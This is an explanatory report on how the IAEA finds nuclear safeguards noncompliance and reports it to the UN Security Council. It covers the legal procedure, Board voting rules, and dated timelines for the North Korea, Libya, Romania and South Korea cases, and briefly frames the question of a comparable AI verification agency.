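# How long the IAEA takes to find noncompliance and report it to the Security Council, and whether an AI agency could be faster

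## How the IAEA finds noncompliance and reports it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in 1957. Its checks, called safeguards, became nearly universal after 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) committed its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its material and the agency verifies the declaration. At the end of 2021, the IAEA applied safeguards of some kind in 185 states, according to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*.

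The IAEA itself can do little to punish a state that breaks its agreement. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. Its main recourse is to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Based on findings it made between 1991 and 2011, the IAEA reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Some of these cases took weeks and others took years. The difference also matters for AI, because proposals for an international agency to verify limits on AI development often use the IAEA as their model.

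The IAEA's technical staff gather evidence of noncompliance, and member governments judge it. The staff, including the inspectors, make up the Secretariat, which is led by a Director General whom the Board of Governors appoints for four years. The Board consists of 35 member states. The General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, elects 22 of them, and the outgoing Board designates the rest for their advanced nuclear technology. A state can be on the Board when its own case comes up, as Iraq was in 1991.

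### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure in a few sentences. Inspectors must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any noncompliance that it finds, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article sets no deadline in days. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who has studied every case up to 2015, thinks the drafters were "charmingly naive" to assume that this would happen quickly. Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that no case had moved straight through the steps in the Statute.

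In practice, a case begins with an inconsistency. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they measure and observe, and they take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared material. Analysts in Vienna add satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. The information from governments matters most for secret sites. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, notes in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the agency lacks.

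Heinonen also describes how the staff classify what they find. A mismatch between records and observations is a "discrepancy". If it involves a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for instance), the staff treat it as a possible "anomaly" and tell the Director General. A refusal to let inspectors in also counts as an anomaly, as does a satellite image of what looks like an undeclared facility. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, explains that a case first goes through a section head and a division director to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who decides whether it is credible enough to take further. No rule limits how long this may take, but the Director General receives a monthly list of open discrepancies and anomalies.

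The state then gets a chance to explain. Inspectors may raise the matter on the spot with the plant's operator. If that fails, the Department of Safeguards writes to the national authorities to ask for more information or access, and it sometimes calls the extra access a "visit" to keep tensions low. After that, the Director General can call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. Findlay says the Secretariat prefers to settle matters quietly and at the lowest possible level. A state that made an honest mistake can then correct it without disgrace, and the agency avoids embarrassment if the mistake was its own. This stage also has no deadline, so a state can prolong it for a long time by answering each letter only in part.

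If a state's answers do not satisfy the IAEA, it has one stronger tool, the special inspection. This is an inspection that is additional to the routine ones or that covers places and information outside the routine arrangements. The agency may request one when it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate for it to do its job. The agency and the state must first consult "forthwith", and inspectors can enter additional locations only if the state agrees. If the state disagrees, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in an urgent case the Board can tell the state to give access before the dispute is settled. The Director General does not need the Board's formal approval to request a special inspection, but Fisher and Mayhew report that the IAEA had not invoked the right again since North Korea refused one in 1993, and they describe it as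 profoundly politicized.

The Director General then reports to the Board. The word "thereupon" in the Statute suggests that he simply passes on whatever the inspectors give him, and the Board's own rules oblige him to bring it any fact that may require its intervention "as a matter of urgency". Directors General have nonetheless treated the timing as theirs to decide. In 2003, during the Iran case, the United States wanted Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance", while France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not want the Board to make a finding yet. ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers for advice, and they concluded that he could decide whether and when to report noncompliance to the Board, and whether to use the word at all. Findlay records that the Secretariat then avoided the word in the cases of Iran, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria, and left the judgment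 to the Board. The report may be oral or written, and Board members often receive a technical briefing before the debate.

The Board can ask for more inspections and another report, which it almost always does. It can also call on the state to cooperate, or make a noncompliance finding, which is a formal decision under Article XII.C that the state has broken its agreement. The state may take part in the discussion even if it has no seat on the Board. It cannot appeal a finding, because the agreements exclude such findings from arbitration, so litigation cannot delay the report to the Security Council.

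Once the Board has decided to report the state, the Director General prepares and sends the papers. The press and even Directors General have often called this step a "referral", which annoys the agency's lawyers. The Statute uses only the word "report". The difference matters somewhat, because "referral" suggests that the Board hands the case over, when the IAEA actually keeps working on it. The Board reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", to signal that it was not asking the Council to act. The Council does not have to act on any report, and it has no deadline if it does.

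### "Shall report" and "may report"

The rules for finding and reporting noncompliance come from both the Statute and safeguards agreements. Comprehensive safeguards agreements all follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the template deal with suspected breaches. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the form that individual states sign, repeats them under the same numbers and in nearly the same words.

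Paragraph 18 covers urgent cases. If the Board, after a report from the Director General, decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that no nuclear material is going to weapons, it can call on the state to take that action without delay. Paragraph 19 covers cases of doubt. If the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" (the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, above all for weapons), it "may make the reports" provided for in Article XII.C. In doing so, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards have given and offer the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

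So the Statute has "shall" where the agreements have "may". Does the second word cancel the first?

John Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that "may" does not release the Board from its duty to report a breach it has found. On his reading, the two verbs apply to different situations. Under Article XII.C, the Board must report once it has found noncompliance. Paragraph 19 applies when the Board knows less than that, and gives it an extra power to report a state without proof of diversion. The diplomats who negotiated the template expected that inspectors would hardly ever be able to prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to be able to act anyway. Carlson relies on a history of the negotiations, compiled by American participants in 1984 and long classified, for the claim that paragraph 19 was meant to let the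 Board use its statutory powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance".

Carlson uses the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. Suspicion alone is not enough, because the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. But if a state has failed to declare material, the burden is on the state to show that the failure had nothing to do with diversion. Refusing to cooperate, for example by blocking a special inspection, is itself a serious breach, so the Board can then find noncompliance without deciding where any material went.

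Heinonen instead takes "may" at face value and concludes, in the UNIDIR paper, that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion. Fisher and Mayhew describe some drafting history that fits his view. The Secretariat's first draft of paragraph 19 explicitly mentioned compliance, but the reference was removed after intensive consultations with member states. Fisher and Mayhew think the final wording leaves the Director General and the Board some discretion over what counts as willful noncompliance.

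Carlson's reading seems to fit the text better, because "may" in paragraph 19 applies to an inability to verify, not to a finding of noncompliance. Practice fits the rival reading better, since the Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 but did not report it to the Council until 2006. The choice of reading matters less for speed than it appears to, because even a Board that must report every finding can delay making one, and no court or other body can force it to decide. The promise of "every reasonable opportunity" also gives a state a legal argument for more time.

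Article III.B.4 of the Statute also obliges the agency to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence that arises from the agency's work, even without a finding of noncompliance. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when suspicion is strong but the evidence is not conclusive.

### A breach that nobody has defined

This process depends on the term "non-compliance", which has no agreed definition. The Statute uses the term without defining it, and the NPT and INFCIRC/153 do not contain it. The Secretariat's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, but that definition is circular and the glossary has no legal force. Neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a better definition.

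Carlson would reserve the term "noncompliance" for a material breach, which in treaty law means the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. He thinks a breach has to be very serious to deserve the Security Council's attention. Findlay uses the word in its ordinary sense, for any breach, however small. A third definition, based on paragraph 19, would call a state noncompliant whenever the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. Fisher and Mayhew reject this definition as too broad because it would include a country whose reactors are in a war zone that inspectors cannot safely enter.

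The Board's decisions do not show a clear threshold either. In 1992 Romania disclosed that its former government had secretly carried out laboratory-scale reprocessing (the chemical treatment of used nuclear fuel) in 1985. The Director General described this to the Board as noncompliance, and the case went to the Security Council for information. In 2004 and 2005 the Board looked at the cases of South Korea and Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. It considered the breaches serious but did not find either country in noncompliance. Carlson's explanation is that the Board was satisfied that there had been no diversion, and that both failures came from problems such as poor training and weak regulators.

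Sources disagree on how many states the IAEA has found in noncompliance. Carlson, Findlay, and Fisher and Mayhew each count six. Heinonen counts four, because he puts Romania and Libya in a separate class of states that had already taken corrective measures. In Romania's case, the Board's chairman took note of what the Director General had said, and the Board did not adopt a resolution.

Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to work out a common understanding of noncompliance, mainly for the sake of consistency. Findlay doubts that a carefully worded definition would settle much, because the hard cases are the ambiguous ones and governments would argue over how the definition applied to them. He may well be right, but the lack of a threshold still causes delay. Members haven't agreed on the point at which the evidence is sufficient and the Board has to decide, so a member that prefers to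 wait can always ask for one more report.

### When the Board meets and how it votes

According to Findlay, the Board holds regular meetings in March, June, September and December. Wikipedia's *Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists five meetings a year. The fifth is probably the one held after each General Conference, when the Board elects its chairman. So a case that just misses one regular meeting may wait about three months for the next.

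The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* (February 1989 version) require the Board to meet whenever its chairman, the Director General or any single Board member asks. IAEA members without a Board seat can also call a meeting over an urgent matter concerning inspectors' access. The normal notice is 72 hours, and the chairman can waive it in exceptional circumstances. Under these rules, the Board could find noncompliance three days after the Director General's report, if it thought that gave the state a reasonable opportunity to respond.

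The Board can find noncompliance by a simple majority, though press accounts differ on whether it needs two thirds. Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the amount of the budget and a simple majority of those "present and voting" for other questions, unless the Board adds a category to the two-thirds list. The 1989 rules add some, such as the appointment of the Director General, but not noncompliance. Some accounts may have confused the majority with the quorum, which is two thirds of the members.

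The rules treat a member that abstains as not voting, so a finding can pass with few votes in favor. With 24 of the 35 members present, the minimum for a quorum, and 20 of them abstaining, a finding would pass by three votes to one. No vote has been that extreme, but the Board did find Syria in noncompliance in 2011 with 17 votes, fewer than half of its members, against six; 11 abstained and one was absent. A tied vote fails. Once the Board rejects a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. Governments that want a finding therefore have good reason to count their likely votes first and to hold off if they might lose.

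The Board tries to decide by consensus, a custom diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna", and votes only when consensus is clearly out of reach. This gives reluctant members time, even though the formal rule would let a bare majority act within days.

### Five dates for every case

There is no single figure for how long the IAEA took to find and report noncompliance in each case, because people count from different starting points and to different end points. Using the same five dates for each case makes the cases comparable.

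| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| First evidence | The day on which specific evidence of the suspected breach first reached the Secretariat or became public |
| First report to the Board | The day on which the Director General first told the Board of the suspected breach, orally or in writing |
| Finding | The day on which the Board formally decided that the state was in noncompliance |
| Report to the Council | The day on which the Board decided to notify the Security Council; the Director General's letter follows |
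| First Council action | The day on which the Council first adopted a resolution on the case or issued a presidential statement, a nonbinding summary of its members' view |

The finding of noncompliance and the report to the Security Council often happen on the same day, because one resolution can contain both decisions. They can also be months apart, as they were for Iran.

The length of the delay depends on the date from which it is measured, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium in a sample from a country's research center on January 10. The Secretariat spends five months on letters, meetings and a second visit. On June 10 the Director General tells the Board, and on September 10 the Board makes a finding and reports the country to the Security Council. The IAEA took three months counting from the first report to the Board, or eight counting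 from the first evidence. Suppose also that another government had photographed the site two years before the laboratory result and told nobody. The delay is two years and eight months if measured from the photograph, though for most of that time the IAEA had nothing to act on.

The count for each case starts at the first report to the Board, which is easier to date than the first evidence and marks the same event every time. Starting from the first evidence would better show how long a breach went unanswered, but that date is the hardest to establish because governments rarely disclose when their intelligence services first knew. Counting from the first report makes the IAEA look faster than it was, because it excludes the months the Secretariat spent questioning the state beforehand.

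## North Korea, 1992 to 1993

The IAEA found North Korea in noncompliance 311 days after its first inspection there, but only 38 days after Director General Hans Blix presented the evidence to a closed meeting of the Board. Blix's report reached the Security Council five days after the finding. Findlay considers North Korea the first case to follow the Statute's procedure even roughly.

| Date | North Korea |
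|---|---|
| First evidence | July 1992, when inspection results began to contradict the country's declaration |
| First report to the Board | February 22, 1993 |
| Finding | April 1, 1993 |
| Report to the Council | April 1, 1993 (the Board's decision); April 6 (Blix's delivery) |
| First Council action | April 8, 1993, a statement by the Council's president |

The second date is somewhat debatable. According to Findlay, Blix told the Board the results of each round of inspections from June 1992 onward, and in December the Board called on North Korea to cooperate fully, so the governors must have known of some trouble before February. But the February 22 report is the earliest on the dispute in the IAEA's official account of the case, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

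### Six years without an agreement

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. It had 18 months to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but the agreement entered into force only on April 10, 1992, more than six years after North Korea joined. During that time, it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang. The physicist David Albright describes the reactor's design as ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. He recounts in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that the press reported in 1989 a long, narrow building nearby that looked like a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA had safeguards on an older research reactor at the time, but not on the newer reactor or this building.

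The IAEA could not treat North Korea's delay in concluding a safeguards agreement as noncompliance, because the agency verifies compliance with those agreements and not with the NPT. The NPT has no compliance body of its own. In September 1991 the Board passed a resolution urging North Korea to conclude its agreement, but it could do little else.

The delay did make the IAEA wary. Before the agreement took effect, Blix and one of his deputies said publicly that they would go to the Security Council if North Korea failed to list all its nuclear facilities. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections, which many observers took as partly a message to North Korea.

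### How the samples dated the plutonium

North Korea submitted its declaration on May 4, 1992. The declaration listed the separation plant, under the name "Radiochemical Laboratory", and a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Findlay writes that it left out both, but Blix told the Security Council that it included them, in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) later published. When Blix toured Yongbyon in May 1992, officials told him that the quantity was about 100 grams, which is too little for even a crude bomb, and that they had separated it in a single campaign in 1990. They also said that they had separated a few grams in an experiment in the 1970s and had then built the laboratory without first building a pilot plant.

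The first inspection ran from May 25 to June 7. Over the following months, inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste from its separation. They also collected samples by wiping the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium. The plant's operators were willing to help but had no equipment for sampling the most radioactive waste, so they improvised. North Korean officials said some of the operators received excessive doses of radiation as a result. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed the samples.

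The wipes from the glove boxes could reveal when someone had purified the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium that has built up so far, and this sets the clock back to zero. From then on, new americium accumulates at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms still left, the time since separation in years is roughly

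t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

The formula ignores the decay of the americium, which is far slower. In a sample from the middle of 1992, a ratio of 0.05 would point to a separation in 1991, a ratio of 0.10 to one in 1990, and a ratio of 0.16 to one in 1989. The ratio does not depend on the amount of plutonium, so a smear of dust is enough to date a separation, but the ratio cannot show how much plutonium there is in total.

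According to Albright, the results suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

Comparing the plutonium with the waste raised the same suspicion. Plutonium from a single batch of fuel should have the same mix of isotopes in the finished product as in the traces left in the waste, but at Yongbyon the mixes differed. Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match, and concluded that there had to be two more gloves somewhere. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. The isotopes indicated that the fuel had undergone more irradiation than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

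North Korean officials tried to explain some of the inconsistencies. They said that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly a reactor irradiates its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the inconsistencies. It could not account for the rest, above all the glove box measurements, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its version.

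Inspectors considered two possible explanations for the missing plutonium. If North Korea had separated extra fuel from the old research reactor, the missing amount was a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken extra rods from the newer reactor, the amount could be several kilograms, perhaps enough for a bomb. The samples could not show how much was missing, and the amount is still unknown. The newer reactor shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) still treats it as uncertain whether operators unloaded the core then. If the Board had waited in 1993 to learn the amount, it might never have reached a finding.

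### Seven months of asking for explanations

The inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992, but Blix did not formally request a special inspection until February 9, 1993. Of the 311 days, 260 passed between the first inspection and this request.

The agency had a sensible reason to start slowly. As Blix later told the Council, first declarations often contain mistakes, which closer investigation normally clears up. North Korea was new to safeguards and very isolated, so it might have made mistakes because it didn't know the rules. The agency took more samples, asked for operating records and asked the authorities questions. In May, North Korea had also invited agency officials to visit any site they liked, declared or not.

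In September the officials took up the offer and asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that might hold nuclear waste. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building under military control near the Radiochemical Laboratory. The officials saw one story containing some military equipment, and they had no instruments that could detect a hidden basement.

That autumn the agency received American satellite pictures of the same building, taken over several years. The early ones showed two stories, and trenches that might have held pipes running from the laboratory. In the later ones, earth banked against the walls hid the lower story. Other pictures showed a second site, laid out like a waste store that inspectors knew from Iraq. Later images showed earth on top, newly planted trees and shrubs, and no road. Waste mattered because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A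 few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

The pictures did not lead to a quick confrontation. During the fourth inspection, Blix telephoned his chief inspector at Yongbyon and told him to tell the North Koreans they had to declare the waste sites and open them to inspection. In November he offered to send senior officials to Pyongyang. North Korea instead proposed talks in Vienna, which were held on November 30 and December 1. Blix asked North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, for access to both sites and for samples. Choi said that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but he did not refuse. The IAEA left the talks with the understanding that the sixth inspection team would get the missing information in January.

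Blix called this a request for a "visit" because he thought North Korea would find an informal visit easier to accept than a special inspection, which the agency had never requested at an undeclared site. This choice delayed the formal request by about ten weeks, counting from the Vienna talks. On January 9 he first mentioned the articles on special inspections. A delegation went to Pyongyang on January 20 and warned that the agency could not verify the declaration without access. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and objected that the agency had learned of them from a third party. The sixth inspection team then spent almost two weeks in discussions and returned without an explanation or a visit to either site.

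It is hard to say how much of this patience was necessary. The talks produced little technical information, and North Korea would probably have refused a formal request in December too. But its safeguards agreement promised it every reasonable opportunity to explain, and the record of offers made it difficult for North Korea to argue that it had not had that opportunity.

### Satellite pictures before the Board

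On February 9, the IAEA formally requested records that could explain the inconsistencies and permission to visit the two sites and take samples. Choi offered more talks and came to Vienna on February 20. In two days of discussion, North Korea provided some data about the reactor but did not grant access to the sites.

On February 22 Blix reported the impasse to the Board, which met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. Agency experts explained the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste, and the governors saw the satellite pictures of the two sites. According to Findlay, this was the first time the Board had seen American intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake.

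North Korea also argued that the United States, with which it was still formally at war, had fabricated the intelligence, and that opening one military site would lead to demands for the next. The IAEA had a fairly strong reply. Its own samples had raised the doubts, and it used the pictures mainly to work out where to look for the missing waste. Blix added that a site within a nuclear center was not exempt from inspection because it held military equipment, and he later offered to discuss ways to protect genuine military secrets.

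On the Board, France, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly supported a special inspection, while Brazil, China, India and Russia resisted directing North Korea to accept one. Findlay cites a press report from the week before the meeting that Blix was holding back and relying on persuasion for the time being. The opposition on the Board may explain why its resolution took "serious note" of the inconsistencies but did not accuse North Korea of noncompliance. It hardly explains the long delay that autumn, which was due more to the Secretariat's own preference for talks.

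The text that the IAEA reproduced shows that the Board met on February 22, 23 and 25 and adopted the resolution on the 25th, without a vote. The agency issued it as a document dated February 26. Findlay dates the resolution to February 23 in one place and February 26 in another, and Blix wrote February 26 in a cable to Choi.

Two parts of the resolution sped up what followed. The Board decided that access to the sites was "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18 of the safeguards agreement. Heinonen explains in the UNIDIR paper that this obliged North Korea to grant access. The Board also told Blix to report back within one month, at a meeting called for that purpose.

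### Thirty-eight days to a finding

Blix asked North Korea to accept a March 16 visit by an inspection team. Choi answered on March 10 that his country was in a "state of semi-war" because of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and that it could not yet consider a visit. On March 12 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, so Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement remained in force and that the inspectors still wanted to come. On March 16 Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive them.

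The Board met again on March 18. It confirmed that the agreement was still binding and set March 31 as the date for Blix's next report, which gave North Korea a few days more than the original month. The next day, Blix warned Choi that he would have to report noncompliance if North Korea did not grant access by March 31. In his last telex, on March 30, Choi offered consultations on the agreement but ruled out any discussion of special inspections.

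On March 31 Blix reported to the Board that North Korea was in noncompliance. It had refused to give him the information and access to sites he had requested, and had refused access to the inspectors who were due to check its declaration. He said the agency therefore could not verify that there had been no diversion. The laboratory results had given the agency good grounds for asking to see the sites, but the refusal alone was enough for a finding of noncompliance.

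The Board made its finding on April 1 by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained (Whitaker, 1993, *Pressure on Pyongyang increases*, in the British newspaper *The Independent*). Russia had resisted in February, but this time it neither voted against nor abstained, and on the day of the vote it joined Britain and the United States in calling on North Korea to comply. North Korea's refusals and its announced withdrawal had probably made further delay harder to defend.

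The timing of the Board's meetings also helped. The February session was a regular one, and the next seems to have been scheduled for June. Without the extra meetings in March, the Board might not have returned to the case until around June 12, the day the withdrawal was due to take effect.

In the resolution, the Board found that North Korea was in noncompliance and that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion. It decided to report both findings "as required by" Article XII.C of the Statute and "in accordance with" paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement. Findlay thinks the Board probably cited both texts to be safe. The wording also gives some support to Carlson's view that the Board must report any noncompliance it finds.

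The Board asked Blix to make the report on its behalf. He sent the written version to the UN Secretary-General and briefed the Security Council in person on April 6.

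## Libya, 2003 to 2004, and other states that reported themselves

The Board found Libya in noncompliance on March 10, 2004, 82 days after Libya announced that it would give up its secret weapons programs and 79 days after Director General ElBaradei first reported to the Board. The Board had found North Korea in noncompliance only 38 days after the first report on it, even though North Korea blocked the inspectors and Libya let them in everywhere. Most of the difference arose because Blix had questioned North Korea for about seven months before he showed the Board his evidence, while ElBaradei went to the Board three days after Libya's announcement and investigated afterward.

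| Date | Libya |
|---|---|
| First evidence | December 19, 2003, when Libya made its announcement |
| First report to the Board | December 22, 2003 |
| Finding | March 10, 2004 |
| Report to the Council | March 10, 2004 (the Board's decision); March 11 (ElBaradei's letter) |
| First Council action | April 22, 2004, a statement by the Council's president |

### From the announcement to the finding

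On December 20, the day after the announcement, ElBaradei received about 20 Libyan officials in Vienna. The IAEA summarized their disclosures in a statement two days later. For more than a decade Libya had been trying to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at high concentrations, a bomb. It had imported natural uranium and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment, and had built and dismantled pilot plants. The officials said that Libya had not produced any enriched uranium. According to Findlay, they also admitted that Libya had documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

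ElBaradei reported to the Board on December 22. His report is not public, but Findlay presumes that it set out Libya's revelations and promises and left the question of noncompliance for later. From December 27 to 29, ElBaradei toured nine sites in Libya with technical and legal experts. Libya agreed to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to act from December 29 as if it were in force. A second team, which included specialists in centrifuges and nuclear weapons, worked in the country from January 20 to 29.

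ElBaradei's written report followed on February 20 and described a much older program than the first disclosures had suggested. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Praises Libya for Disarmament Efforts*, Libya began its enrichment work in the early 1980s, revived it in 1995 and imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, as recently as 2001. Between 1984 and 1990 it also irradiated small amounts of uranium in its research reactor at Tajura, which was under IAEA safeguards at the time, and separated plutonium from some of it.

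As in the Iran case, ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance" and wrote that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its agreement. Goldschmidt, who ran the Department of Safeguards at the time, calls this a distinction without a difference in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). The wording did not delay the case, since the Board made its finding 19 days later and used the word "non-compliance".

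The Board acted at its March meeting, before it had a complete account of Libya's program. It could have met sooner but had little reason to hurry, because Libya had admitted the breach and was giving up the equipment. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (2004) passed the Board's resolution to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. In the resolution, the Board asked ElBaradei to keep reporting until the Secretariat had a "complete and coherent understanding" of Libya's nuclear activities. That took until September 2008, when the agency told the Board that the issues were no longer outstanding.

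### What Britain and the United States already knew

The 82 days do not include the roughly two decades in which Libya hid nuclear work from inspectors. Libya's safeguards agreement had been in force since July 1980. The agency acknowledged in December 2003 that it had not known about the enrichment program.

The American and British governments knew more than the IAEA did. A senior American intelligence official told reporters that the United States had had indications of the program since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, but its published intelligence reports did not mention them. In March 2003, Libya approached Britain and began secret talks with the British and American governments. In October, German and Italian authorities stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American and British experts visited Libya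 that month and again in early December, and the intelligence official said they saw dozens of sites.

Neither the American nor the British government told the IAEA about the visits. ElBaradei later wrote that he had sensed "something askew" at a meeting in the British embassy in Vienna in May 2003, but he learned of them only when the news became public. On December 21 he met American and British intelligence officers at his home and berated their governments for keeping such a serious violation from the agency.

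Counting from Libya's approach to Britain gives about a year instead of 82 days, and counting from the American suspicions gives at least four years. Some of this delay may have been unavoidable. The talks might have failed if the IAEA had opened a case during them, and Libya eventually gave up chemical weapons and long-range missiles too, which safeguards do not cover. But the agency could not do its job during those months because the governments with the evidence had decided to handle the matter themselves. ElBaradei could report to the Board so quickly because those governments had already spent nine months persuading Libya to confess.

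### Who would remove the equipment

Britain and the United States at first planned to ship Libya's most sensitive material, equipment and weapon designs to the United States and verify them there, without the IAEA. Libya objected and insisted that the agency carry out its verification role, apparently because it trusted a multilateral body more. ElBaradei had said that the agency would verify Libya's nuclear activities by itself. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) called this the third quarrel between the agency and the Americans in less than a year, after those over Iraq and Iran.

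When ElBaradei read in the press that American and British officials were about to fly to Tripoli to start removing equipment, he telephoned Peter Jenkins, the British ambassador to the agency. ElBaradei said that if they went ahead, he would tell the Board that their interference meant he could no longer carry out his responsibilities under the NPT.

The two sides settled the dispute on January 19, 2004, when ElBaradei met John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, and William Ehrman, his British counterpart. The IAEA announced that day that it would do the verification, and the two governments would remove the items from Libya. The Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program* reported that the removal would start only after verification was complete.

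In practice the two jobs seem to have overlapped. The agency's team arrived on January 20 and stayed until January 29, and an American C-17 transport plane landed near Tripoli on the evening of January 25 (Tobey 2014, *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*). The overlap did little harm because the equipment and documents were part of the agency's evidence and were to stay under its seal and in its legal custody, even abroad, until it had checked Libya's declarations. The quarrel may explain part of the three weeks between ElBaradei's visit and the inspection team's arrival, but it does not seem to have delayed the finding.

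### A report for information only

On Carlson's reading of the Statute, the Board had to report Libya once it had found noncompliance. But the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq a year earlier, and Libya wanted reassurance that no Security Council member would use the report as a basis for military action. So the Board asked ElBaradei to report the matter "for information purposes only", and in the same sentence commended Libya for what it had done to correct the noncompliance.

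The Board chose this wording because a country that was handing over its centrifuges hardly threatened international peace, and because the Board wanted to show that it had the case under control. Governments were also thinking of Iran, whose case had been before the Board since 2003. Iran might be more willing to cooperate if it saw that Libya had confessed without being punished.

The words "for information purposes only" do not bind the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a situation threatens international peace and what to do about it, and nothing in the IAEA Statute lets the Board limit what the Council does with a report. Any member of the Council could have proposed sanctions on Libya the next day. Libya's protection was political. The Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, also always have seats on the Board, and Findlay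 infers that they had at least acquiesced in the wording. The Council's other ten members had no say in it unless they were also on the Board. The Council simply took note of the Board's resolution in its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004).

### Romania and South Korea

The wording came from Romania's case 12 years earlier. In late April 1992, during a reorganization of the nuclear research institute at Pitești, staff found about 100 milligrams of plutonium outside the area where the institute accounted for its nuclear material. Scientists had separated it in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection "without delay", the kind that North Korea refused the following February. ElBaradei, then an adviser to Blix, later wrote that the government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further.

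Inspectors went to Romania in early May and confirmed the account. Blix first told the Board on June 16, and the next day the Board's chairman asked him to report the matter to the Security Council for information. Blix's letter is dated July 2. The case took about two months, but the breach had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

South Korea also reported itself, but the Board treated it differently. South Korea's additional protocol entered into force in February 2004 and required a broader declaration than before. While preparing it in June, officials discovered that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. They told the IAEA in August, and inspectors arrived the same month. Over the autumn, it emerged that South Korean scientists had also separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, converted uranium from one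 chemical form to another, and tried a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981. South Korea disclosed the chemical enrichment only after the IAEA asked about it.

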